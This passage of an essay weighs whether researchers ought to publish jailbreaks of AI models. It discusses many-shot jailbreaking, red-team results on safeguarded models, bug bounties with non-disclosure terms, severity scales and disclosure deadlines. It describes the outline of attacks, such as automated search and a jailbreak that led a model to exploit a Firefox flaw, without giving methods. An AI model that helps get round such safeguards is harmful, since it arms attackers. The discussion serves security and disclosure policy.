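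Anthropic made an argument similar to the ethics statement's in April 2024, when it published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. It had first shared the details confidentially with other AI companies and academics. It said that the technique was simple and that others would probably discover it soon. It also said that current models did not yet pose catastrophic risks but future ones might, so jailbreaks should be worked on before then. This argument explicitly had a time limit. By June 2026 the company judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models and with significant uncertainty. A researcher who relied on the 2024 reasoning would then have to explain why it still applied.

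Others have begun to treat an attack's simplicity as a reason to withhold it. In November 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy reported a jailbreak that needed no program, but kept the working prompts to themselves. They told WIRED they were being careful because the method was probably easier than people would think. Zou and colleagues had cited simplicity as a reason to publish, but unskilled people can use a simple attack as soon as they see it.

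The tests of Fable 5 followed a similar pattern in 2026. AISI disclosed that it had a jailbreak, roughly how long it took and what it could and could not do, but not the method. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic asked to attack its safeguards, reported exploiting a Firefox flaw through a jailbreak that took five days to adapt to the final version. It tested an Opus model fitted with similar safeguards, and its public account also leaves out the method. These reports are enough for customers to learn that the safeguards can be broken, which is most of what Kolter wanted product builders to know in 2023. But other researchers cannot repeat the attacks to check them or test new defences against them.

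### Reporting flaws to companies

Researchers who find a jailbreak and do not want to publish it need somewhere to report it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and co-workers proposed adopting more of the practices used in software security. They wanted a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of good conduct for the people who look for them. They asked companies to run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. They also wanted a way to pass reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

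The last proposal fits the 2023 attack especially well because the weakness extended beyond the four companies that the team told. However, a shared channel would have given more people the details before publication, making a leak more likely.

Companies have put more effort into bounties, which pay people to find jailbreaks. Gray Swan, the suffix team's company, runs one with Anthropic in which the organisers choose the target and the tools. By 5 June 2026 its public competition had drawn about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, on an Opus model with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants found two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all hacking tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

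Bounties often come with secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology questions, and a non-disclosure agreement covered participants' prompts, results and communications. In 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site that handles reports of software flaws. In its two announcements, Anthropic promises to review submissions but mentions no date after which the finder may publish.

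The objection is that such programmes let a company decide what the public learns about its product. The company chooses who may take part and which tasks count, and it writes the summary. The Gray Swan competition shows that this can distort results without anyone intending it. Anthropic admits that participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and that they could not go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Participants could therefore barely use the kind of automated search that broke the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic partly made up for this with its own automated attacker, which completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

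Anthropic's draft severity scale raises a related worry because it gives a jailbreak the full score for "discoverability" if the technique is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating. Anthropic would also allow a higher rating when nobody can fix the problem soon. The scale thus gives researchers the most reason to stay silent about such flaws, even though the product's customers have the strongest claim to know about them.

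Companies have a good reply to part of this. A secret jailbreak is less dangerous than a public one, and a scale that ignored the difference would measure risk poorly. Companies can also disclose that a flaw exists without revealing the method. Anthropic, for example, published an unflattering finding by AISI that its testers had broken the new safeguards within hours. Government testers also provide some check. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

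That check leaves out businesses that build products on these models and have no contact with AISI or the US government. In June, Anthropic complained that it had to answer for a jailbreak based on evidence it had not been fully shown. Its customers are in a similar position whenever it assures them that a reported jailbreak was minor.

The bounties follow software security in having the finder warn the vendor privately, but they set no deadline after which the finder may go public. Letting finders announce at least the flaw, its severity and the products affected from a fixed date would give outsiders some leverage without publishing the attack. The companies have reason to accept such a deadline, since they are keeping their strongest models behind safeguards for the long term. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors released in September, describes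 the same division between a guarded public version and one with fewer safeguards.

For working code, the 2026 models justify a stricter rule than release after a fixed deadline. If a program reliably unlocked Astra's full hacking abilities and OpenAI still had no defence after 90 days, publishing it would give attackers those abilities and would mainly let defenders confirm what the announcement had already told them. Researchers who need the program to test defences could get it privately. Someone would again have the awkward task of deciding who counts as a researcher, but refusing a few honest applicants is easier to justify when the alternative is letting anyone download a program that gets Astra to write exploits.
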